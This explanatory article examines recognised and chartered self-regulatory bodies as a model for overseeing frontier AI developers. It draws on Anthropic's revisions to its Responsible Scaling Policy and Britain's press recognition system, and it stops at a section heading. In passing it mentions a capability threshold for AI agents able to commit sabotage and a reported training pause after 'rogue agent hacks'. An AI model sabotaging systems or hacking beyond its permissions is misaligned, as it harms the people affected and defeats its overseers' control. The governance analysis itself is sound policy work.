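# Recognised and chartered self-regulatory bodies for AI developer codes

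## What is a recognised self-regulatory body?

A recognised self-regulatory body is a private organisation that enforces a code of conduct on an industry's firms and that a separate body has certified as fit to do so. The firms usually set up and pay for the regulator. The certifying body checks the regulator against published criteria but does not regulate the firms itself. The criteria cover matters such as who sits on the regulator's board, where its money comes from, what its code contains and how it handles breaches. Britain has had such a scheme for the press since 2014, and in 2026 companies, officials and scholars proposed private regulators for the developers of the most capable AI systems.

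Those developers already have written safety rules, but most of the rules are company documents that the developers can change themselves.

### A code its author can rewrite

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted largely of conditional promises. If a model reached a stated level of capability (enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, for instance), Anthropic would have to put matching safeguards in place, and if they were not ready it would have to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented this as a public promise not to train or deploy a model capable of causing catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

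Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026, replacing it with two lists in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). One list contains the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, and the other contains measures it thinks the whole industry should take but will not commit to alone. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that strong protection against the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by state-level attackers now appears only among the industry recommendations. They also note that Anthropic kept every safeguard it already had in place.

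Anthropic (2026) explained the change in a post on the same day, giving three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved blurry. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they ended. Second, politics had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone seemed unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that judged the most demanding security standard currently impossible.

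The underlying argument, which Anthropic sets out in the policy itself, is about collective action. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

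The old pledge bound Anthropic less than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in the earlier versions. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They still count the change from the old pledge as a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a published report admitting to high risk will not get the same reaction.

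How Anthropic changes its policy matters more here than whether each change was right. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with power to appoint some of the company's directors. Nobody outside the company and the Trust has to agree. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions, five of them that year. Some amendments tightened the policy. An April 2026 revision, for example, let the Trust demand outside review of the company's risk reports, according to Anthropic's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Others loosened it. After finishing one round of tests three days late, the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it amended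 a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that rushed tests are worse tests, and it called the footnote change a minor revision. It may well be right on both counts.

Anthropic also assesses its own progress against the safety goals it publishes. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one goal, on finding ways around its own safeguards, as complete nearly three months before the target date, based on the company's own comparison.

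There is a serious case for letting the company write its own rules. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that because AI changes quickly, a rigid promise can commit a developer to measures that do little for safety, or tempt its staff to satisfy only the letter of a rule they think unreasonable. The old thresholds also gave the company a motive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed one, since doing so would have triggered very burdensome measures or a halt. Anthropic still paused work after dropping the pledge. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it halted the training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) reported that in late November the company held back the general release of new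 advanced models and delayed its next training run by six weeks.

But a company can end a voluntary pause as freely as it began one. Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to let codes change, but a much weaker reason to let the regulated company decide every change. Anthropic itself writes in version 3.0 that third parties should ideally determine which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough, and that independent bodies might do some of this by voluntary means in the shorter term. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he describes the company's actions so far as voluntary and unilateral. A recognised self-regulator is one candidate for the third-party role that Anthropic describes.

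### The four parts of a scheme

The **code** is the set of safety and conduct rules that developers agree to follow. Outsiders can learn little from its wording alone, because a code's strictness on paper doesn't show whether it is well enforced or useful in practice.

The **self-regulator** is the private body, set up or funded by the industry, that writes or enforces the code. It interprets vague thresholds, judges whether safeguards are adequate, and decides the consequences of a breach, all of which Anthropic now does for itself. If the body also controls amendments, a single member can no longer loosen a rule just before it takes effect, though the members together might do so if they dominate the board.

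That possibility is the reason for a **recognition body**, which certifies whether the self-regulator meets set criteria. According to the Press Recognition Panel's *Call for information on the effectiveness and future direction of press regulation* (2025), its certificate is supposed to guarantee that a press regulator is independent and financially secure, holds its members to robust standards, handles complaints impartially and offers cheap arbitration as an alternative to court. The Panel periodically reviews the regulators it recognises. Impress, the only one it has approved, gained recognition in 2016 and has passed three reviews since. A recognition body for AI would do the same job but need different criteria, since arbitration does little for someone worried about a stolen model.

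Any scheme that firms may decline to join also needs a **joining incentive**, meaning a legal or commercial advantage reserved for members, or a burden on firms that stay out. Even a regulator with a sound code, an independent board and a clean certificate has no authority over the firms it was meant to regulate if they choose not to join. Lawmakers could, for example, offer members some protection from lawsuits. They could also make membership a condition of doing business, which would make joining compulsory.

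### Who writes, who enforces, who can overrule

People use "self-regulation" for several quite different arrangements, which vary in who writes the rules, who enforces them, and who can overrule the enforcer.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | Who can overrule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | The company | The company | Nobody outside the company | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
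| Industry self-regulator | An industry body | The same body | Nobody outside the industry | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US) |
| Recognised self-regulator | The self-regulator, within the recognition criteria | The self-regulator | Nobody in a single case; the recognition body can withdraw its certificate | Impress (UK press) |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | The SRO, subject to a government agency's approval | The SRO, under the agency's eye | The agency, then the courts | FINRA (US brokers) |
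| Government regulator | A public agency, under statute | The agency | The courts and the legislature | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) |

Suppose a developer releases a model without finishing the tests that its code requires, and the self-regulator does not penalise it. In a purely industry-run scheme, nothing further happens. Under recognition, the decision also stands, but the recognition body can count it as evidence of weak enforcement at the next review. If the pattern is bad enough, it can withdraw the certificate, and members lose whatever advantage came with it. This sanction is severe but slow, and it affects the whole scheme, including members who did nothing wrong. A supervisor, by contrast, can correct the individual decision. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes this kind of supervision in American finance, where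 the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the rules of FINRA, the brokers' regulator, and hears appeals against its sanctions. In Thomas's version for AI, the supervising agency might also go to court to suspend a model if the private regulator failed to act.

An agency that can overrule a self-regulatory body can reverse strict decisions as well as lenient ones, so a government could use it to help or punish a particular company. A recognition body has no such power over individual cases. People who agree about the risks of AI can still disagree about whether a soft regulator or an interfering state is the greater danger.

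An industry can also be under more than one of these arrangements at once. American nuclear operators created an industry body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also regulates them. Thomas points out that the government does not supervise the industry body, which is why it is in a different row of the table from FINRA.

AI has no full equivalent of either yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, coordinates risk management among its members, which as of April 2026 included every major frontier laboratory except xAI. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO" because it lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. He proposes that a new agency "recognize" the Forum, but the term is confusing here because the agency would also approve the Forum's rules and review its decisions, while recognition in the British sense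 involves only granting a certificate.

### What a charter adds

A charter is a legal instrument that creates a body and sets out its purpose, its powers and how the charter can be amended. Recognition is a judgement that one body makes about another. In the British press scheme, the Press Recognition Panel is the chartered body, and Impress is the regulator it has recognised.

A self-regulator could itself be given a Royal Charter, as many British professional bodies have been, including those for accountants and engineers. A charter gives a body standing and a defined purpose, but it is not evidence that the body currently regulates well. The case for chartering the recognition body is stronger, because a charter can make its instructions difficult to change. Somebody powerful will want to change them if the body refuses a certificate to a regulator that large companies have paid for, or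 grants one to a regulator that ministers dislike.

How difficult a charter is to amend depends on what kind it is. The monarch grants a Royal Charter on the advice of the Privy Council, which in practice means on the advice of ministers, and amendments normally go through the same process. The press charter also requires a two-thirds majority in each House of Parliament for any amendment, because ministers would otherwise have a good deal of control over a body meant to be independent of them. A legislature can instead create a body by statute, as the US Congress has often done. Legislators then debate the terms in public, and a later legislature can rewrite them by ordinary vote.

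Another difference, which affects the incentive to join, is that a Royal Charter cannot by itself alter the legal rights of people who have not agreed to it. Protection from lawsuits, compulsory membership and fines on outsiders all need legislation. A purely chartered scheme can therefore provide a trustworthy examiner, but Parliament has to provide any legal reason to submit to the examination. In the United States, which has no Royal Charters, Congress or a state legislature would have to provide both.

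### What the codes contain and whom they cover

Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic with similar frameworks, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the earliest. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all draw on the company frameworks. A code of practice for developers spells out the AI Act's requirements in more detail. An AI self-regulator would therefore have existing frameworks and laws to build on.

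Capability thresholds are at the centre of such a code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: one covers help for people with basic technical training, and the other covers help that would let a well-funded team do without one of the world's few leading specialists. The third covers AI systems with access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy to commit sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates research, and is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include such automation. Deciding whether a threshold has been crossed takes judgement more than measurement, and a self-regulator would spend much of its time on these decisions.

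Anthropic tests its models against the thresholds and publishes risk reports. It must send a report to outside reviewers only if the Trust asks, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The company also commits to keeping filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, and defences against the theft of model weights.

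Incident reporting is the least developed part of Anthropic's policy. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company must tell its board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public, but does not have to. Duties to inform a government come from laws such as SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a California state office. A shared code would have to specify whether members must also report incidents to the self-regulator, and how soon.

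The body's rules would bind "frontier developers", the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, though each scheme defines the term differently. According to an analysis in Lawfare, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have provisions that apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. This threshold is meant to spare small firms, although start-ups dispute that it does. Thomas suggests a mixture of computing power, revenue and research spending, and expects perhaps a dozen members, whereas FINRA has more than 3,000.

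## How does the British press recognition system work?

Britain created its press recognition system after a scandal over phone hacking by newspapers. In July 2011 the government announced a public inquiry into the culture, practices and ethics of the press. Sir Brian Leveson, the judge who led it, reported on 29 November 2012. Newspapers at the time answered to the industry's own body, the Press Complaints Commission. Leveson agreed with the leaders of the three main parties that the commission had failed.

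### Why Leveson wanted a certifier

Leveson proposed that the press set up and pay for a new, independent regulator, and that a law set requirements for the regulator and create a process for checking that it met them. Without that check, another industry body might have failed like the last one, and the public would have had only the publishers' word that it was better. A state regulator would have given politicians power over the newspapers that investigate them. According to *Leveson recommends legislation to underpin independent self-regulatory system*, a news report from the same day, he insisted that his proposal "is not, and cannot be characterised as, statutory regulation of the press".

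His argument depended on the difference between regulating newspapers and examining their regulator. The body certifying the regulator would have no say over any article, and no publisher would have to join the regulator.

Leveson suggested that Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, should check, and keep checking, that the press regulator was independent and effective, according to Full Fact's *Q&A*. Ofcom had the expertise and would cost less than a new body. But a minister appoints Ofcom's chair and approves the choice of its chief executive, as a post on the media-law blog Inforrm (2012) pointed out in response to Leveson's report. A ministerial appointee would therefore have helped decide whether to recognise the newspapers' regulator.

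### Why politicians chose a Royal Charter

David Cameron, then prime minister, disliked both Ofcom's role and the idea of a press law. In his statement to the House of Commons on 18 March 2013 (*Prime Minister's statement on Leveson*), he gave three reasons for using a charter instead. He thought a charter could achieve Leveson's aims without legislation. He feared that publishers would boycott a statutory scheme, making it ineffective in practice. And he objected in principle to a press statute, because later politicians could more easily add new obligations to it. The second reason now looks weak, because most large publishers also refused to take part in the chartered system.

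Labour and the Liberal Democrats would not accept a charter that ministers could amend at will. Eaton (2013) reported in *David Cameron caves in over Leveson* that, after talks that lasted until 2.30 in the morning, the Conservatives conceded that any amendment would need a two-thirds majority in Parliament and that the press would have no veto over appointments to the board.

After the agreement, Cameron told the public that the scheme had no statutory underpinning, while Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, told them it did. The Charter was sealed on 30 October 2013, and the Press Recognition Panel was legally established on 3 November 2014.

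### Who appoints the Panel

The *Royal Charter on Self-Regulation of the Press* puts the Commissioner for Public Appointments and an Appointments Committee between ministers and the Panel. The Commissioner, an official who oversees how public bodies fill their posts, chooses the committee's members and decides how many there are. The committee's chair must be a public appointments assessor. Serving editors, publishers and ministers may not join the committee. Neither may members of the United Kingdom's legislatures, except members of the House of Lords who have had no official party affiliation for five years. For the first board, the committee picked the Panel's chair, and then the committee and chair together picked the other members. The Panel must have between four and eight members besides the chair.

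The same exclusions apply to the Panel, except that it also bars former editors of relevant publications, who can sit on the Appointments Committee. The rules for the Panel's staff are stricter about ties to the state, excluding civil servants and both serving and former legislators.

After the first round of appointments, the committee has no further role and the Panel's board chooses its own new members. Before an appointment can take effect, the Commissioner must confirm in writing that the process was fair, open and based on merit. Members serve for five years, with a possible extension of up to three. Only the board can dismiss a member, by a two-thirds vote and with written reasons, for being unwilling, unable or unfit to do the job. These rules would make it hard for ministers to pack the board, but they also give outsiders little power to correct it if it chooses its members badly.

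Public money paid for the Panel's first three years. The Charter provides that regulators should then pay fees to cover the cost of examining them, up to £300,000 a year over three years for an application and £220,000 a year for a later review. Both caps rise with inflation. A regulator owes the fee whether it passes or fails, so the Panel does not lose it by refusing a certificate. If the Panel runs short because of litigation, an unscheduled review or a wholly unforeseen event, it can ask the Exchequer for more. The Exchequer must pay, but decides how much is necessary.

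### From application to withdrawal

An independent body can apply if it was formed by or on behalf of publishers to regulate their publications. The Panel's board must make the decision itself. If it is satisfied that the applicant meets the criteria, it must grant recognition, and it cannot add tests of its own. It must consider some broader ideas from Leveson's report, such as credible powers and reliable funding, but it may not refuse an applicant for ignoring any recommendation of his that the Charter lists as optional.

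Many of the criteria use words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so the Panel had to decide what would count as evidence. Inforrm's *Recognition Panel launches Charter criteria consultation* (2015) describes how the Panel asked the public about possible indicators before it took any applications. One indicator now in use is whether a regulator negotiates its next funding settlement so late that the talks might affect, or appear to affect, its board's independence.

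Recognition makes the applicant an "approved regulator" under the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Under section 34, a judge generally cannot award exemplary damages (money that punishes the defendant, on top of compensation) against the regulator's members in cases such as libel, harassment or misuse of private information. Judges can still award them against publishers outside the scheme that show outrageous disregard for someone's rights. A member can lose the protection if its regulator was "manifestly irrational" in penalising it or in deciding not to, so the courts provide a weak check on the regulator's individual decisions. Section 40, a stronger incentive concerning legal costs, was still not in force in 2017.

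The Panel reviews each recognised regulator after two years and then every three years. It can hold an extra review only in exceptional circumstances, such as serious breaches of the criteria, and only if there is a significant public interest. It must give the regulator notice and reasons, and publish a report of its findings.

After any review, the Panel may withdraw recognition if the regulator is failing the criteria or if the Panel has too little information to tell. A regulator therefore cannot protect its recognition by withholding evidence. The Panel must give at least three months' notice, and it can cancel the notice if the regulator fixes the problem. A regulator can also ask to give up its recognition.

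The Press Recognition Panel has no power over publishers that stay out of the recognition system. According to its guidance for the public, the Panel cannot tell any publisher or regulator what to do. It can only report, and each year it must inform Parliament, the Scottish Parliament and the public if there is no recognised regulator or if the system does not cover all significant publishers. By February 2025 it had published nine annual reports on the system.

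### The 29 recognition criteria

The Charter's third schedule contains 29 criteria, numbered 1 to 23 plus six with letters (8A to 8D, 12A and 19A). The High Court later referred to 23 criteria, and the Panel's 2015 consultation listed 28. The Panel now counts 29.

| Group | Criteria | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Board independence | 1–5 | An independent panel nominates the chair and members; most members are independent of the press; no serving editors, ministers or elected legislators |
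| Funding | 6 | The industry and the board agree on funding for four or five years; the board certifies that the budget is adequate |
| Code and guidance | 7–8D | The board adopts the code, which covers conduct, privacy and accuracy; the regulator advises the public and runs a whistleblowing hotline |
| Complaints | 9–16, including 12A | Publishers handle complaints first; the board decides unresolved ones, free of charge, and can order corrections and apologies |
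| Powers and sanctions | 17–19A | The board can investigate on its own initiative and impose fines, but cannot prevent publication |
| Records | 20–21 | The regulator publishes each member's compliance record and an annual report |
| Arbitration | 22 | The regulator offers inexpensive arbitration of legal claims, in principle free for claimants |
| Membership | 23 | Any publisher can join on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |

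Criterion 1 requires appointments to the regulator's board to be free of "any influence from industry or Government". Setting up the regulator, paying for it, and taking part in appointments as the other criteria allow do not count as industry influence. The Charter therefore allows an industry to fund its own regulator, and relies on the appointment rules to keep the board independent.

A substantial majority of the regulator's appointment panel must be demonstrably independent of the press. The panel must include at least one person with current experience of the press and no more than one current editor. It can nominate only as many people as there are vacancies on the board, and the board must accept them all, so existing members can't choose the most agreeable name from a longer list.

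Editors may sit on the committee that advises on the code, but they may not advise on complaints or help decide them. The Charter gives them an important part on the committee, "although not one that is decisive". An AI self-regulator would need a similar division between advising on rules and judging complaints, since many of the people who understand the newest models work for the developers.

Other criteria would be harder to apply to AI. Criterion 17 does not allow the regulator to stop anyone from publishing anything, but an AI regulator would probably want some power to block a model's release, because many rules in a developer code concern whether a model is safe enough to release. The Charter also sets a guideline for fines of up to 1 per cent of a publication's turnover, with a maximum of £1 million before adjustment for inflation. For a company above the revenue threshold in SB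 53, that maximum would be well under 1 per cent of its annual revenue.

The criteria mostly concern what a regulator can do. It must have the power to fine its members, but it need not have used it. The criteria set no minimum number of members and don't require proof that members behave better than publishers that haven't joined.

### How hard the Charter is to change

Two-thirds of those voting in each House of Parliament must approve a draft amendment to the charter. If the change concerns a matter within the Scottish Parliament's powers, that parliament votes on it instead, with the same majority required. The Panel's board must then agree unanimously, so a single member can block a change that every legislator supports. Finally, the monarch approves the change in the Privy Council. Corrections of clerical errors do not need a parliamentary vote.

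Both parliaments must approve abolition of the Panel by two-thirds of those voting, but the Charter does not require the Panel's consent. Legislators who could not persuade the Panel to accept new criteria might therefore still be able to abolish it. If only one parliament votes for abolition, the Panel survives but loses whatever functions that vote affects.

The Charter uses the Crime and Courts Act's definition of a publisher as it stood on the day after the Charter was sealed. Parliament therefore cannot change which publishers the Charter covers by amending the Act later.

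A clause in what was then the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Bill supports this. It prohibits ministers from recommending changes to certain charters, or the dissolution of the bodies those charters create, until the ministers have met any requirement for parliamentary approval in the original charter. The clause does not mention the press and, as tabled, covers any body chartered after 1 March 2013 "with functions relating to the carrying on of an industry". A recognition body for AI developers would seem to fit that description, so if its original charter required parliamentary approval for changes or dissolution, the clause would support that requirement too.

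Public Law for Everyone's *Leveson, the royal charter and entrenchment* (2013) explains how limited that support is. The clause restrains ministers but not Parliament. It is ordinary legislation, so a later government could repeal it by a simple majority, using the Parliament Acts if the House of Lords refused consent. Ministers would then no longer need two-thirds of each House to change the Charter. Repeal would be politically damaging, and the security of the whole arrangement depends on how damaging it would be.

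A government might not need to amend the Charter to weaken the system. The Charter's amendment lock protects the Press Recognition Panel and its criteria, but not the incentives meant to bring publishers in. Those incentives are the advantages members get in court, which come from the Crime and Courts Act, and Parliament can amend that Act in the normal way. The Panel's *Annual Report on the Recognition System* (2025) describes 2024 as a year in which Leveson's recommendations on independent self-regulation suffered a "rolling back".

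### Impress wins recognition

The Panel consulted the public three times on Impress's application for recognition and granted it at a public board meeting on 25 October 2016. By the following summer, Impress regulated 22 publishers with 37 publications, some of them very local. Most large publishers had instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which did not intend to apply for recognition. IPSO covered about 2,600 titles and roughly 90 per cent of the national, regional and local press by circulation.

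The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, asked the High Court to quash the decision but lost on all six grounds in *News Media Association v Press Recognition Panel* (2017).

The Association first argued that a body with so few members could not be the industry's self-regulator, and that Leveson had expected any recognised body to have substantial support. The judges replied that the Charter contains no such test, and that its drafters had specified a majority where they wanted one. Leveson had considered requiring a body to include more than half the industry, but worried that this would let a few big publishers block any scheme they did not lead. The court thought a size requirement would also defeat the incentives, since large publishers could remove them for everyone by not joining. It noted that the Association had proposed several different thresholds during the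 case.

The reasoning is convincing as a reading of the Charter, but it means that recognition is not evidence of how much of an industry a regulator covers. Under the same criteria, a body for AI developers could gain recognition even if it had no frontier developers as members.

The next two grounds concerned Impress's funding. Impress relied overwhelmingly on a trust set up to pass on money from Max Mosley's family charity. Mosley had campaigned for stronger press regulation since 2008, when the *News of the World* printed photographs of him. Under Criterion 6, funding "should be settled in agreement between the industry and the Board". The Association took this to mean that the industry must pay. The court held that members only had to agree to the funding arrangement, whoever supplied the money, and that publishers did so by joining Impress. It pointed out that the Association had told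 the Panel much the same thing a year earlier.

Leveson had written that members must fund any regulator the industry establishes, which is hard to reconcile with this ruling. The judges thought he was contrasting private with public money and was not concerned with which private source paid. In case that reading was wrong, they also argued that he had accepted outside help with start-up costs, and that the start-up period could reasonably last four years. Impress still had a grant in 2025, long after those four years, so its compliance now depends on the court's main argument.

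The Association also claimed that Mosley's money made Impress look dependent on him. The funding trust could end or reduce its grant on ten days' notice if its trustees reasonably thought that the money was no longer needed or that payment was no longer practicable. The Panel had examined the funding agreements and judged them strong enough to prevent material influence, and the court agreed. The court said the Association had shown little more than that Impress's directors might subconsciously want to please their funder, which fell far short of the legal test for apparent bias. The judges added that a test this easy to meet would disqualify almost every applicant, including one funded by its members' fees.

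If any source of money can make a regulator's directors want to please the people who provide it, one could equally conclude that every regulator needs more protection from its funders. The court only had to decide whether the Panel had acted lawfully, and it did not address this wider problem.

The fourth ground was alleged bias on Impress's board. One member, Martin Hickman, had co-written a book highly critical of the newspaper company News International. The Charter requires members who can act fairly "in the view of the appointment panel", and the court took those words literally. The Panel had to be satisfied that Impress had a competent appointment panel, but it did not have to assess each board member itself. Hickman could withdraw from any case involving News International, which had ruled out joining Impress anyway. Complaints about other board members came too late because the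 Association had not raised them with the Panel.

The two remaining grounds concerned the code. When Impress was recognised, it was using the Editors' Code, an existing industry code, while it drafted a replacement. The Association objected that the Panel had approved Impress on the basis of rules it planned to discard. The judges rejected this objection because the Charter's preamble refers to the Editors' Code as a possible starting point. The regulator decides what its code contains, and the Panel can hold an extra review if a new version falls short, so a recognised regulator can change its code before the Panel reviews the changes.

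Finally, the Association argued that the code committee had to include serving editors. The court rejected this because the Charter provides only that the committee "may" include them. The committee did have a serving editor.

### The third review

The Press Recognition Panel's *Cyclical review of the recognition of IMPRESS under the Royal Charter* (2025) describes the third review of Impress. Impress submitted evidence, mainly about what had changed since the previous review. The Panel's staff asked the public for information, wrote to the publishers that Impress regulates, and made two visits to inspect case files and other documents. They then wrote an assessment of every criterion, with a recommendation that did not bind the board.

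The board met on 22 April 2025, with representatives of Impress present to answer questions. It reviewed all the evidence first, because several criteria overlap, and then decided on each criterion in turn. Impress met all 29, and the Panel announced the result in June.

The review covered real cases as well as Impress's paperwork. Staff asked Impress what it had done after a failure of service in one complaint. Shortly before the meeting, a member of the public emailed to allege that Impress had breached the criteria in handling another complaint. The board decided not to delay its decision while staff looked into this, because it could open an extra review if the allegation proved correct.

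The Press Recognition Panel asked for less on sanctions. Impress confirmed that it had never issued a fine but would do so in an appropriate case, and the board accepted this because the criterion requires only the power to fine. The Panel's *PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper* (2026) cites the Culture Secretary's concern that IPSO has never fined a publisher either. The Panel also notes that IPSO has never launched a standards investigation. The comparison is not quite fair to Impress, whose members are mostly small, but neither regulator's willingness to impose a heavy penalty on a powerful member has really been tested.

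The next review will begin in November 2028, more than three and a half years after the last decision. That interval may be adequate for a press code, which changes slowly, but Anthropic revises its safety policy much more often. A recognition body for AI that kept to the British timetable would therefore have to rely on extra reviews, which the Charter allows only in exceptional circumstances.

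## What makes firms join a recognised scheme?

The press regulator Impress has been recognised since 2016, but no national newspaper has joined it. Parliament had expected that publishers might stay out, so in 2013 it passed a rule on legal costs that would have made staying out expensive. Ministers never brought the rule into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024. Ireland, Germany and the United States have kept the legal advantages they offer members of their recognised schemes, with mixed results.

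### Who joined in Britain

*Press Recognition Panel gives alternative press regulator Impress Royal Charter backing* (Mayhew, 2016) reported that Impress regulated around 40 specialist and local publishers when it was recognised. The High Court later gave a figure of 22 publishers with 37 publications, which suggests that Mayhew was counting publications. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* later counted 109 publishers and 193 titles. By late 2024 the Liberal Democrats, in evidence to the Press Recognition Panel, put the number at "120 plus" publishers. Membership has therefore grown about fivefold since 2017, mostly among small and specialist publications, but Impress still has no share of national newspaper circulation.

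Most large publishers chose IPSO, an unrecognised regulator, which covered roughly 90 per cent of the press by circulation in 2017. Its members agreed to a new funding settlement in 2024, according to IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*. IPSO has repeated that it does not intend to seek recognition.

Some publishers belong to neither body. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handle complaints through their own systems, and other publishers have no complaints system. In its *Response to Ofcom consultation* (2024), the Press Recognition Panel said it could not say how many publishers are in this group.

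How strict IPSO is affects how much a publisher would give up by leaving it for a recognised regulator. The Press Recognition Panel calculates in *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) that IPSO upheld fewer than 1 per cent of the complaints it recorded in each of the last three years, including 53 of 6,284 in 2025. IPSO's spokesperson, quoted in Press Gazette's *Lisa Nandy 'really concerned' by lack of complaints upheld by IPSO*, objected that the total includes complaints about publications IPSO does not regulate and large numbers of complaints about single articles. IPSO's committee upheld 46 per cent of the 115 cases it ruled on. Both percentages are correct, but neither shows how many good complaints IPSO turned away at the start.

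IPSO and a recognised regulator differ more clearly in their powers. IPSO cannot order a publisher to apologise, and it does not control the Editors' Code it enforces, a weakness also noted in a review IPSO commissioned. A publisher that moved to a recognised regulator would have to accept orders to apologise and a code controlled by the regulator's own board.

### How section 40 would have shifted legal costs

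In English civil cases the loser normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Section 40 of the *Crime and Courts Act 2013* would have changed this for claims such as libel and misuse of private information against news publishers. A publisher's costs would have depended on whether it belonged to a recognised regulator.

| | If the publisher loses | If the publisher wins |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rule | It pays its own costs and most of the claimant's | The claimant pays most of both sides' costs |
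| Member under section 40 | It pays only its own costs | The court can still order the claimant to pay |
| Non-member under section 40 | It pays both sides' costs | It pays both sides' costs |

A judge could depart from these defaults if the regulator's arbitration scheme could not have resolved the dispute, or if a different order was "just and equitable in all the circumstances". The section also treated a publisher as a member if it could not have joined, or could not reasonably have been expected to.

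The reasoning behind the rule depended on arbitration, which members of a recognised regulator offer claimants as a cheap alternative to court. A claimant who insists on taking a member to court therefore causes unnecessary expense. If a publisher stays outside the scheme, claimants do not have that alternative, so the publisher is responsible for the expense. During the debates on repeal, Leveson defended the idea in a letter to Baroness Hollins, which the Press Recognition Panel quotes at length. He argued that it would protect people who could not afford to sue a newspaper, and protect newspapers from oligarchs who use the cost of litigation to suppress a story.

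### Why it never came into force

Section 40 would apply only once a regulator had gained recognition, so it could not have punished publishers for failing to join a scheme that did not exist. Parliament still required a minister to make an order before the section could come into force. The Panel sees no good reason for this second condition and speculates that ministers wanted to keep the section as a bargaining chip.

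Impress's recognition in October 2016 met the first condition. A week later the government opened a consultation on whether to commence section 40 or repeal it, and national newspapers printed coupons that readers could send in to support repeal. The Conservatives promised repeal in their 2017 manifesto. In March 2018 the government told Parliament that it would seek repeal at the earliest opportunity, but it did not introduce a bill until November 2023.

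Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May 2024. Two days later, the Media Bill, which repealed section 40, became law as the *Media Act 2024* in the hurried session that clears unfinished business before an election. Labour had previously wanted section 40 brought into force, but it let the repeal through. The repeal took effect on 24 July.

Ministers defended repealing section 40 by arguing that press standards had risen, that IPSO was now a strong regulator, and that the section would burden publishers and discourage investigative journalism. The evidence on standards was mixed. Lord Lipsey told the Panel in 2022 that he doubted widespread phone hacking still took place, but he also warned that improvement might not last. Iain Wilson, a media lawyer, thought standards had improved at first but partly credited a 2016 Supreme Court judgment on privacy.

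Officials estimated the cost at £12 million to £40 million a year in extra legal fees, spread over perhaps 126 cases, according to documents released under freedom of information law. One official warned colleagues not to rely heavily on the figures, but ministers left that warning out of the consultation paper. The Panel compares the estimate with the £1.2 billion that part of the industry reportedly spent on legal fees and settlements over twelve years. That spending shows that large publishers can survive large legal bills, but it is little evidence of whether a local weekly could.

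### The publishers' objections

Publishers objected mainly on principle. Guy Black, a Conservative peer and newspaper executive, said section 40 put "a gun to the head" of a free press for the first time since 1695. Lynne Anderson of the News Media Association told Mayhew in 2016 that it would have "a crippling effect on regional and local newspapers". She also objected to Impress's funding from Max Mosley and said IPSO was already effective and independent. Her association was still campaigning eight years later, and its briefing for MPs, *Media Bill* (2024), supported the repeal.

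The Press Recognition Panel's summary reply to such objections was "Consider the source", which is a poor argument because interested parties can be right. A better argument, from a contributor to Inforrm, is that the Panel is further from politicians than the commission that selects judges, and few people think the state controls the judiciary.

The Panel's independence answers the charge that ministers would control the press through it, but not the objection to section 40 itself, because the pressure to join would have come from Parliament and the courts. A publisher could accept that the Panel was fully independent and still object to a law that charged it for refusing to join.

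Leveson replied that nothing in the section forced a publisher to pay when it won, because a judge could always make a fairer order. Both sides gave the public an incomplete account. Under the section, judges "must" award costs against a non-member unless an exception applied, so by default a non-member paid even when it won. Publishers who said they would have to pay even if they won usually left out the exceptions.

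During the bill's passage, some MPs proposed a compromise that would have dealt with the complaint about coercion by removing the penalty for non-members while keeping the protection for members. The government defeated the proposal, and the final law removed both the penalty and the protection that Impress's members had been promised.

### A joining condition

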